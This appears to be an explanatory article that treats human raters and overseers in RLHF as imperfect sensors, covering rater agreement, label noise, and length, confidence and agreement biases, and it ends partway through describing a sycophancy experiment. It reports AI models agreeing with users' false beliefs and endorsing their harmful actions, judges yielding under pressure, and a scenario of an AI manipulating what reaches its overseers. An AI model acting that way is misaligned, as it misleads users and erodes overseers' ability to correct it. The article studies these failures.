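# Human evaluators as noisy, biased and low-bandwidth sensors in AI alignment feedback loops

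## What does it mean to treat a human evaluator as a sensor?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Much of this work relies on human evaluators, who may be paid raters, users, reviewers or staff who oversee a running system. They read what a system produces, rate it, compare it with an alternative or step in to stop it, and developers use those judgements to change the system. The best-known method, which reached a wide public through ChatGPT, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers learn a reward from human judgements and train a model to score well on it.

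Like a thermometer in a heating system, a human evaluator supplies a reading that something else acts on. Engineers routinely ask how much a sensor's readings scatter, whether they tend to be too high or too low, how late they arrive and which parts of the house they miss. Asking the same questions about evaluators helps predict where training on their judgements is likely to go wrong.

### The thermostat

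In control engineering, feedback means measuring what a system does and using the measurement to correct it. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, starts with the example of a household furnace. The householder sets a target temperature, called the setpoint. When the thermostat's thermometer reads below the setpoint, the thermostat opens the gas valve and the furnace heats the house. When the reading rises a little above the setpoint, the thermostat closes the valve, and the house cools until the valve opens again.

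The plant is the system being controlled, here the house and its furnace. The sensor measures the plant, and the controller acts on the plant based on the gap between the setpoint and the sensor's reading. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* use the same terms, but list the actuator, the device that carries out the action, as a separate part.

Feedback can correct for disturbances that nobody predicted. The textbook's next example is a car with cruise control set to 65 mph. If the controller fixes the throttle in advance at the angle that gives 65 mph on a level road, a 1% uphill grade slows the car by 5 mph. If it instead sets the throttle at ten times the gap between the target and the speedometer reading, the same hill slows the car by about 0.05 mph. The designer doesn't need to know about the hill, but the calculation assumes that the speedometer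 is exact, and human evaluators are not.

### The same loop in RLHF

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) explicitly treats RLHF as a case of feedback control. Reinforcement learning is the controller, the language model is what it controls, and people's judgements supply the signal. In the thermostat's terms, the plant is the AI system and its behaviour, the sensor is the human evaluator plus whatever records the judgement, and the controller is the training algorithm. The setpoint has no exact counterpart, because nobody specifies a target number for "a good answer". Instead, the algorithm tries to raise the measured reward, and the developer's intention enters largely through what evaluators prefer.

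Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the procedure in detail, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the same steps in the same order. The procedure starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two responses to a prompt, A and B, and an evaluator picks the better one. The evaluator never has to write down what makes an answer good. This is the main reason the method exists, since Lambert explains that it was developed to handle goals that are hard to specify.

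A pile of choices is not yet a reward. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, makes the conversion. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r, and that evaluators' choices reflect the scores imperfectly:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal scores give a 50% chance of preferring A, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only differences count, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. The formula can also be used to infer the lead from evaluators' choices. If 73 evaluators in 100 choose A, then A leads by about one point. The inferred lead depends on how often people disagree, so a close call that people judged carefully and a clear case that they judged carelessly can both produce 73 in 100 and get the same lead.

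Training needs scores for far more responses than people can compare. Developers therefore build a reward model, typically a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number for each response. The penalty for each comparison in its training is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the evaluator's choice. This penalty is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. Minimising the total penalty over many comparisons produces a model that can stand in for the evaluators. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT largely reused, was trained with 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed.

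In that last stage the model under training, now called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. It maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the starting model's, averaged over the responses the policy gives, and it is zero when the two models agree. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point and the less it can change to increase reward. The penalty is needed because the reward signal is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and hard optimisation of a proxy tends to overshoot. But the penalty doesn't depend on whether the evaluators judged well, so it slows useful and harmful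 changes alike.

Once the reward model is fixed, the policy trains against a model of evaluators' past judgements, and evaluators rejoin the feedback loop only when they compare new responses. In the 2017 experiments that set the pattern, Christiano and colleagues kept updating the reward predictor while the agent learned. According to Lambert, developers of leading models now run many rounds of training.

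AI alignment feedback loops also use sensors other than human evaluators. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a mathematical answer or runs a piece of code, so no rater has to judge the result. Lambert's September 2026 text presents RLHF alongside this method, as the stage that deals mostly with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify. Some newer algorithms skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from comparisons, but the loop still depends on whoever made those comparisons.

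### Three loops with people in them

Training on ratings is only one of the places where people do the measuring. Raters measure, the algorithm corrects, and the model itself changes.

In live oversight, a person watches an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of actions, such as executing commands or sending messages) work through a task, and can approve its steps or halt it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) analyses such arrangements with a hazard-analysis method from safety-critical engineering. In this analysis, human controllers receive information about the AI through a sensor channel and can respond by changing its standing instructions, adding safeguards, bringing in another model or shutting it down. None of these responses has to change the weights of the model being watched. One person is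 often both sensor and controller, so a misreading can lead to a wrong intervention with no check in between. Barrett and colleagues list incorrect, missing or delayed feedback among the causes of lost control. They add that when the AI acts much faster than the overseer can react, the overseer has to act on predictions of what it will do next, and those may be poor.

The developer's own release cycle, in which users complain, praise or leave and the developer changes the next version, is usually slower than either. It is also a messy way to measure a system, because users can report only the faults they notice, they choose what to report, and a lack of feedback is hard to interpret. Barrett and colleagues warn that a period without accidents can be taken as proof that safety measures were unnecessary when it was really luck. But the release cycle can reveal consequences that raters rarely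 see. For example, a user may lose money by following financial advice that a rater judged only on the page. Complaints can therefore expose faults that the rating loop introduced.

### What can be wrong with a reading

A short equation covers most of the ways in which a judgement can mislead:

y = h(x) + b + v

Here x stands for everything about the system's behaviour that matters. For an answer to a medical question, x would include what the answer claims, whether the claims are true, what it leaves out and what happens to a patient who acts on it. The evaluator's recorded judgement is y. The function h picks out the part of x that affects this judgement, and b and v are errors. This is a small variation on the standard description of a dynamical system. *Feedback for physicists* (Bechhoefer, 2005), a tutorial on control theory, also separates a system's internal state from its measured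 outputs, and notes that there are usually more internal states than outputs.

**Noise**, v, is error that varies unpredictably from one judgement to the next and averages to zero. For example, a rater might misread a sentence or click the wrong button near the end of a shift. If these errors are independent, collecting more judgements of the same response reduces their effect on the average.

**Bias**, b, is error in the same direction across judgements. Averaging a thousand judgements removes nearly all of the noise v and leaves h(x) + b, so the result is precise but wrong. The size of b can depend on the response. Lambert mentions length bias among the complications of RLHF, and if a rater gives extra credit for long answers, b grows with the word count.

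**Blind spots** come from h, which discards part of x. Suppose two patches to a program, x and x′, pass the same tests, but one also deletes the backups. An evaluator who sees only the test results gets the same reading for both, h(x) = h(x′), and couldn't tell them apart by studying those results more carefully. Control theorists study this problem as observability, which is whether the quantity that matters can be worked out from the measurements. In Bechhoefer's simplest case, a system has two independent states and the output is y = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂. If c₂ is zero, the output contains no information about x₂.

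An evaluator who cannot see something directly may still be able to infer it, though. In Bechhoefer's example, only the position of an oscillator is measured, but someone who knows the equations of motion can recover its velocity from the positions over time. A series of readings and a sound model of the plant can together make up for what each reading leaves out. This can help with AI systems only if we have such a model, and the inner workings of a large language model are far less well understood than the motion of an oscillator.

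The equation leaves out two further limits, delay and bandwidth. Delay means that the judgement refers to an earlier state, so y at time t depends on x at time t − τ. Bechhoefer describes a sensor that records its signal faithfully but late. A controller that relies on such a sensor is correcting a state that may have passed. Bandwidth here is the amount of information evaluators can supply per judgement or per unit of time. (Control engineers also use the word for the range of frequencies a loop can follow.) A choice between two responses carries at most one bit, however long the responses are.

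### A thermometer that reads 2 degrees high

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C and its thermometer always reads 2 degrees too high (b = 2), with no noise, delay or blind spot. When the room is at 20°C, the thermometer shows 22°C, so the furnace stays off and the room cools. The system settles when the thermometer shows 20°C and the room is at 18°C. The measured error is then zero, so the controller does nothing to correct the 2-degree shortfall.

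One might hope that a more forceful controller would help. Bechhoefer's equation for a loop with a faulty sensor shows why it cannot. Write L for the loop gain, the strength with which the loop reacts to a measured error. Then

room = L/(1+L) × (setpoint − sensor error) + 1/(1+L) × disturbance

The sensor error and the setpoint are in the same bracket of the equation, so a thermometer that reads 2 degrees high has the same effect on the loop as a householder who wants the room 2 degrees cooler. The example below also includes a cold draught that would lower the room's temperature by 10 degrees if nothing counteracted it. The figures follow from the equation after a small adjustment to the setpoint, which engineers usually make because such a controller otherwise settles slightly short of its target.

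| Loop gain | Degrees lost to the draught | Degrees lost to the sensor offset | Room (°C) | Thermometer shows (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 14.00 | 16.00 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 17.27 | 19.27 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.98 | 17.92 | 19.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 17.99 | 19.99 |

Raising the gain nearly eliminates the draught's effect, but it also passes almost all of the sensor's error on to the room temperature, which converges on 18. The two fractions in the equation always add up to one, so a loop that suppresses more of the disturbance must pass on more of the sensor error, which feedback alone cannot correct.

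If an evaluator scores every response two points too high, RLHF is unaffected, because the difference r(A) − r(B) stays the same and the policy learns the same thing. A bias does damage when it applies to some responses and not others. Suppose A is accurate and hedged, B is confident and slightly wrong, and A deserves a score one point higher. Unbiased evaluators would choose A 73% of the time. If they give confident phrasing two undeserved points, B leads by one point and they choose A only 27% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly will score B higher. More comparisons of the same kind would make the estimate of this wrong difference more precise, and a better training algorithm would raise the probability of B more efficiently.

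Finding such an error requires a measurement from outside the loop. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* describes a thermostat in one author's house, mounted on the other side of a wall from new ovens. When dinner is baking on a cold day, the ovens warm the thermostat, and the author's study gets cold until somebody resets it. The thermostat's readings don't reveal the problem, which the author notices only by feeling cold. For human evaluators, the equivalent is a reference measurement, which is a more trustworthy and usually more expensive check. For example, an expert might spend a day verifying an answer that a rater approved in two minutes.

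The same textbook repeats a story about a worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor realised that the batch was dangerously hot and found the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap. In the equation's terms, y was falling while x got worse, because the worker was cooling the sensor instead of the batch. A household furnace can't tamper with its thermostat, but a language model's output goes directly to the people who judge it and can change what they believe. One of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios is an AI that manipulates the information reaching its human controllers.

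## How noisy are human judgements of AI output, and how much can averaging remove?

An engineer can measure how much a thermometer's readings scatter by reading it many times in a bath of known temperature. There is no comparable reference for which of two AI responses is better, so researchers usually estimate the noise in evaluators' judgements from how often two people choose the same response from the same pair.

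### How often raters agree

The most quoted figure comes from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers chose the same response about 63% of the time, where coin tosses would give 50%. The figure is based on about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were a poor sample. Anthropic also let crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmful, and did not select them on the quality of their labels. OpenAI screened its contractors, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports 72.6% agreement among those who labelled the training data and 77.3% in a separate group.

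Newer agreement rates fall both above and below these. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data, human agreement on 300 sampled prompts was nearly 80%. In *ReFigBench* (2026), where people compared AI reconstructions of scientific figures, independent annotators agreed on 59.1% of 154 pairs.

Some of the disagreement between evaluators comes from ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time and picked opposite winners in only 10% of cases; the rest involved a tie. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that two screened experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items in MultiPref, another preference dataset, when a tie counted as a separate verdict. Neither figure is comparable with Anthropic's 63%, because a third option makes chance agreement less likely.

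Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If raters use two options equally often, 63% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.26 after correcting for chance agreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) includes a study of negative campaigning in which coders agreed 98.7% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.869. That implies they would have agreed about 90% of the time by chance.

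Published kappas can also overstate how well raters agree. In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* dataset (2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the developers removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three ratings per response that agreed most closely. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported 0.890 for the successor dataset after similar filtering. Keeping the ratings that agree would raise kappa even if everyone had answered at random. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) restored the discarded HelpSteer2 ratings, derived preferences from them, and found a kappa of 0.389, along with 0.268 for MultiPref. The filtered labels may well be better for training, but their kappa is a poor guide to how noisy the raters were.

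### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose every comparison has a right answer, two raters each find it with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

At 63% agreement, p is 75.5%, so each rater gets about one comparison in four wrong. The majority of three raters is right when at least two of them are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The table applies the same reasoning to the OpenAI figures.

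| Agreement between two raters | Each rater right | Majority of three right | Majority of five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63.0% | 75.5% | 85% | 90% |
| 72.6% | 83.6% | 93% | 97% |
| 77.3% | 86.9% | 95% | 98% |

These encouraging numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. The equation has another solution, p = 24.5%, because two raters who are each wrong about three times in four would agree just as often. Equal accuracy is also doubtful when one rater is a researcher and the other a crowdworker. If Anthropic's researchers were right 90% of the time, 63% agreement would mean the crowdworkers were right only 66% of the time.

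The calculation also treats all comparisons as equally hard. Suppose instead that 26% are so obvious that everyone gets them right, and the other 74% are so close that raters in effect toss a coin. Two raters still agree 63% of the time (26% plus half of 74%). But a single rater is now right only 63% of the time, and taking a majority vote of more raters doesn't improve accuracy.

Real datasets probably lie between these extremes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same response 68% of the time. For preferences they had first called slight, the figure was 58.6%, not far from the 50% expected by chance. The developers dropped the slight preferences from their tests. That is sensible if the aim is a clean signal, but it also removes the close calls that a good reward model would have to get right.

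Training a reward model is a form of averaging, because the model pools information from many similar comparisons. Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on crowdworkers' choices. We would expect this if training removed some of the noise. A judge who was always right would match a 75.5%-accurate rater 75.5% of the time, while two such raters would match each other only 63% of the time. For the same reason, an automated judge that agrees with people more than they agree with each other may be more consistent than they are without having better judgement.

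### Where averaging stops

Now let evaluators give numerical ratings, each with error variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two evaluators' errors on the same response. The variance of the average of n ratings is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first doesn't, so the variance never falls below ρσ². With ρ = 0.2, averaging five raters cuts the variance to 36% of a single rater's, and averaging twenty cuts it to 24%. No number of raters can cut it below 20%, the level that five independent raters would reach. In general, adding raters can't reduce the variance below what 1/ρ independent raters would achieve.

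Errors become correlated when raters follow the same ambiguous instruction or are fooled by the same plausible mistake. For any single response, such an error behaves like a bias, so adding more raters from the same group won't remove it. Across the whole dataset it may look like noise, because it can raise some ratings and lower others.

Averaging over many responses can hide disagreement between groups of evaluators. Jha examined the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them. Yet both groups ranked the six AI models in the same order, because most of the differences cancelled out. This was partly luck, since Jha estimates a 28% chance that switching groups would change the rank of at least one of six models, and an 86% chance with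 ten models spread over the same range. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so it may benefit less from this cancelling, although Jha did not train one to check.

### Weighting unequal raters

A simple majority vote counts every rater equally, regardless of skill or care. The Dawid-Skene method instead estimates how reliable each rater is, without needing to know the right answers. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates against them. It then uses those error rates to work out new answers, giving reliable raters more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

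In the simplest case, with two equally likely answers, a rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). One rater with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20, and three with 60% accuracy have a combined weight of 1.22. When all three disagree with the more accurate rater, that rater is right 73% of the time.

The method needs raters who overlap on many items, and preference datasets often lack them. *HelpSteer2* used about 1,000 annotators, who rarely rated the same samples. The method also assumes that raters' errors are independent given the right answer. If three out of four raters keep accepting the same fluent mistake, the method will score the fourth as unreliable. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites studies in which a simple majority vote beat Dawid-Skene when 10 to 20 fairly good annotators labelled each item.

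Evaluators can differ widely in reliability. For *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues gave ten people a 20-question rationality test, then had them mark GPT-4's answers to similar questions as right or wrong, twice. High scorers repeated 92% of their verdicts and differed from the expert labels on 8% of items. Low scorers repeated 45%, less than the 50% expected from coin tosses, and differed on 34%. Alsagheer and colleagues recommend screening evaluators and weighting them by reliability. But the study had only ten participants, a single PhD student wrote the expert labels, and people who do well on rationality questions would be expected to mark them well too.

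Rater reliability is harder to predict where there is no answer key. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied people who rated how harmful various prompts were on a 100-point scale. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in how consistent the raters were. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, though some of that gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so weighting raters by reliability can change what a system learns to refuse as well as reduce noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

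### Do raters know what they chose?

Averaging and weighting both assume that a rater has a preference to report. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a technique from psychology called choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose between two faces, the experimenters secretly switched them, and 87% of the switches went unnoticed.

Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, Wu showed the participant one response on a new page, said they had selected it, and asked why it was better. In four trials per person, it was the response they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of these 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One participant picked an answer explaining that Lucifer's link with the morning star comes from Venus. When shown the rejected answer,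 which calls Lucifer a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

This doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because ordinary annotation software records the click as it happens and nobody swaps the responses afterwards. Participants also had to spot the swap from memory, with only one unfamiliar text in front of them. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, they raised no objection but gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen. Another 35.5% of the justifications were too vague to match to either response, and only 21% clearly defended the substitute. The study shows that people often have a poor understanding of why they chose something, but it has a small sample and a single author, and AI models did the initial coding of the justifications. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing choices only 56.1% of the time, which is a more direct sign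 of noisy labels.

Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges on 200 pairs each, calmly telling each model that it had preferred the response it had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. The models could still see their earlier answers and reasons. When Wu had them first give only a choice, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Models gave way far more often when openly pressed to reconsider, at a median rate of 91.4% across the thirteen models that Wu tested cleanly. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini but none of the 2026 flagships, so newer judges may do better.

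In the last experiments, Wu tested how much label noise a reward model can tolerate. Wu trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF after swapping the preferred and rejected labels on a random share of the pairs. The reward margin, the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses on untouched test pairs, halved at 16.3% swapped labels for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs that a model ranks correctly, fell much less. In the smaller model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and 4.5 points with 30% swapped.

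Some arithmetic explains the difference. If evaluators would prefer A with probability P, and a random share s of the labels gets flipped, the observed probability is

s + (1 − 2s) × P

If people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, flipping 16.3% of the labels lowers that to 77%. In the Bradley-Terry model, A's lead falls from 2.2 points to 1.2, but A stays ahead. A smaller margin does less harm than a change in the ranking, because halving every reward has the same effect on training as doubling the penalty β, and a developer could compensate by lowering β. How much the ranking changes depends on which pairs are mislabelled. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model reversed 40% of its preferences, compared with 23% when the clearest pairs were swapped. People are presumably most likely to mislabel the close pairs.

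To see how this affects a model's output, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, had a corrupted reward model pick the best (best-of-N selection), and scored the pick with the uncorrupted model. At 50% corruption, the picks were no better than random ones, as expected, since labels flipped half the time contain no information. The corrupted model's scores for its picks still rose as it chose from more candidates, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first four. A developer without a clean reference would see only these rising scores. Wu didn't run full reinforcement learning, and notes that reward models in real use are typically far larger and may tolerate more noise.

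### Disagreement that isn't error

Comparisons often have no right answer, though this section has assumed one so far. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" for disagreement that comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and "signal" for disagreement that comes from people's own beliefs and experiences. Averaging treats both the same way. If 60% of people want a short answer and 40% want a long one, a majority label records only the preference for short answers, and adding raters just makes that result more certain.

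Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref response pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In the samples they read, verbosity contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. For example, a prompt asking whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift drew responses of 356 and 53 words. Mistakes or broken output contributed to only 14% and 24% of disagreements, respectively. Reward models trained on majority labels favoured one response about as strongly when people had disagreed as when they had agreed.

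Still, reading a pair of responses can show that people had reasons to disagree, but not that each person would give the same verdict again. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one annotator had scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Asking the same people twice distinguishes differences in taste from inconsistency, because someone with a settled taste should repeat their choice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choices 68% of the time. This suggests that inconsistency could account for a good deal of ordinary disagreement, though the figure comes from ten people and a different task.

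Asking about each quality separately can also reduce disagreement. *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and safety separately instead of giving one overall preference, and agreement rose from 61.65% to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Some of the earlier disagreement presumably came from people weighing the two differently. Where differences of taste remain, developers can keep the individual votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on the share of votes each response received, such as 60–40. This preserves the fact that people were divided, but it can't show whether they disagreed on principle or were guessing.

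### Training losses that allow for noise

Instead of collecting more judgements, developers can change the loss, the penalty that a reward model minimises in training. The simplest noise-robust losses assume that each label has the same probability ε of being flipped, whatever the responses say. The formula for flipped labels can then run backwards:

P = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If 74% of labels favour A and a fraction ε = 20% of labels are flipped, the true preference for A is 90%. But 74% is equally consistent with a true preference of 74% and no flipped labels. Developers can't estimate ε from the choices alone, so they need repeated judgements or a reference measurement.

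The correction backfires when errors depend on what the responses are like. In the earlier example comparing an accurate, hedged answer A with a confident, slightly wrong answer B, unbiased evaluators would choose A 73% of the time, but a bias toward confident answers cut this to 27%. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 10% would "correct" 27% to 21%, moving further from the unbiased 73%. The formula always pushes an observed preference away from 50%, so it strengthens the majority's preference even when the majority is wrong.

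More elaborate methods let the flip rate vary between comparisons, but Wu points out that these methods still assume the pattern of errors can be identified. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer noise models could account for some of the inconsistency they found. But they object that a flip rate treats having no opinion and being swayed by the wording as the same kind of error, though the two need different remedies.

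## Which errors do evaluators share, and can they be calibrated out?

Averaging evaluators' judgments cannot remove an error that most of them make in the same direction. Researchers have mainly studied biases towards long answers, confident answers, and answers that agree with the evaluator. A developer who knew the size of a bias could subtract it, but the size is hard to measure because a choice looks the same whether the evaluator made a mistake or wanted that answer.

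### Length and confidence

Length bias is well known in reward modeling but hard to isolate. A longer answer often contains more useful information, so preferring it may be reasonable. People also differ about length, and Zhang and colleagues traced many disagreements between annotators to verbosity. A preference for length is a shared error only when evaluators give credit for words that add nothing.

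Confidence is easier to test, because the truth of an answer's claims can be checked whatever its tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) instructed language models to write either authoritatively, as if they knew the subject well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. The tasks included summarising news articles and answering how-to questions. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 examples themselves as a reference.

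Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them when the tone was assertive. They reported more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious responses tended to be shorter, which left less room for false claims. Complicated language barely changed the crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors.

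The researchers concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. They also used language models from 2023, such as Falcon and Llama 2, and newer models' errors may be harder to spot. But better models don't remove the bias, because it lies in the readers.

Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the responses for overall quality and for assertiveness, and the two ratings correlated at 0.68. This correlation doesn't show whether assertiveness raised the quality ratings or good answers sounded more assertive. In an earlier experiment with 900 outputs, refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also marked a response as less factual when it had been written for a different prompt, although they were told to judge its facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a poor first impression affects every other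 rating. If so, asking evaluators to rate each aspect separately won't make the ratings fully independent.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the difference in reward is a weighted sum of the features:

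r(A) − r(B) = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Each φ is +1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. Each α is the weight that best accounts for people's choices. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters did.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Other things being equal, an effect of that size turns an even choice into 56–44, a lead of 0.24 points in log-odds. This bias is modest, and agreement may have coincided with some quality the regression did not include.

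Later work has narrowed the finding. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined HH-RLHF and two other datasets with a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied in size between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where the user deserved agreement. People who are right and prefer to be told so are not making an error, but simply counting agreeable responses would treat their preference as one.

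People also prefer wrong answers for reasons other than flattery. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and produced two kinds of response to a user who believed one of them. One explained why the user was wrong, and the other agreed as convincingly as possible. Each convincing response was the one that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconceptions were harder.

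These crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so an answer that agreed with those users did not flatter them. They preferred a false answer because it was persuasive and they couldn't check it. A developer could reduce this error by giving them a reference book, but that would do little to reduce the bias of evaluators who want to hear that they are right.

Averaging also affects the two errors differently. If a conservative and a progressive both rate the same answer about taxes, their political leanings partly cancel. But in HH-RLHF, as with the rating buttons in a chatbot, people rate answers to their own messages. Each rewards answers that match their own politics, so the averaged ratings still reward agreeing with whoever asked.

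Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in five AI assistants of the time. The behaviour continued in later models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which seven model families agreed with wrong beliefs an average of 63.7% of the time (range 46.6% to 95.1%) after a plain statement of opinion such as "I believe the answer is X".

### AI that takes the user's side

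People can't check advice about a quarrel by looking it up, as they can with an answer about geography. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often AI models side with people who ask for personal advice, and how this affects those people.

Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models on three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 general requests for advice, with replies from Reddit users or professional columnists for comparison. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault, and included only posts where the community had ruled against the writer. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as adding a supervisor's signature to a document without permission. They counted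 only replies that took an explicit position on the user's action, and calculated the share that endorsed it.

| Messages | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by AI models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts ruled against the writer | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Potentially harmful actions | No comparison | 47% |

The study's abstract reports that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) *Fortune* article, *Sycophantic AI tells users they’re right 49% more than humans do*, repeats the claim. Taken literally, 49% more than the human rate of 39% would be 58%. The models' rate was 87%, which is 48 percentage points higher and more than double. The 49 is therefore a number of percentage points. Cheng and colleagues don't show how they calculated it, but it matches the average of their main figures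 for the three datasets, 48, 51 and 47. The first two are differences from the human rate. The 47 is the models' own endorsement rate for harmful actions, for which the study gives no human rate. For the Reddit posts, a relative increase would be undefined because the human rate is zero.

The 87% is the average of the models' individual rates, which ranged from 77% to 94% in a preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). The measure leaves out replies that took no explicit position, which made up between 57% and 86% of each model's replies to the advice requests and 69% of the human replies. Out of all replies, GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user's action in about 39% and people did so in about 12%. Nine of the eleven models still clearly exceeded the human rate on this count, but Mistral-7B and Qwen, two of the smaller models, did not. Cheng and colleagues ran these tests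 between March and August 2025, so the rates describe models that developers have since replaced.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants then measured the effect on users. In the first two, about 1,600 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model over eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had instructed the model to regard the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

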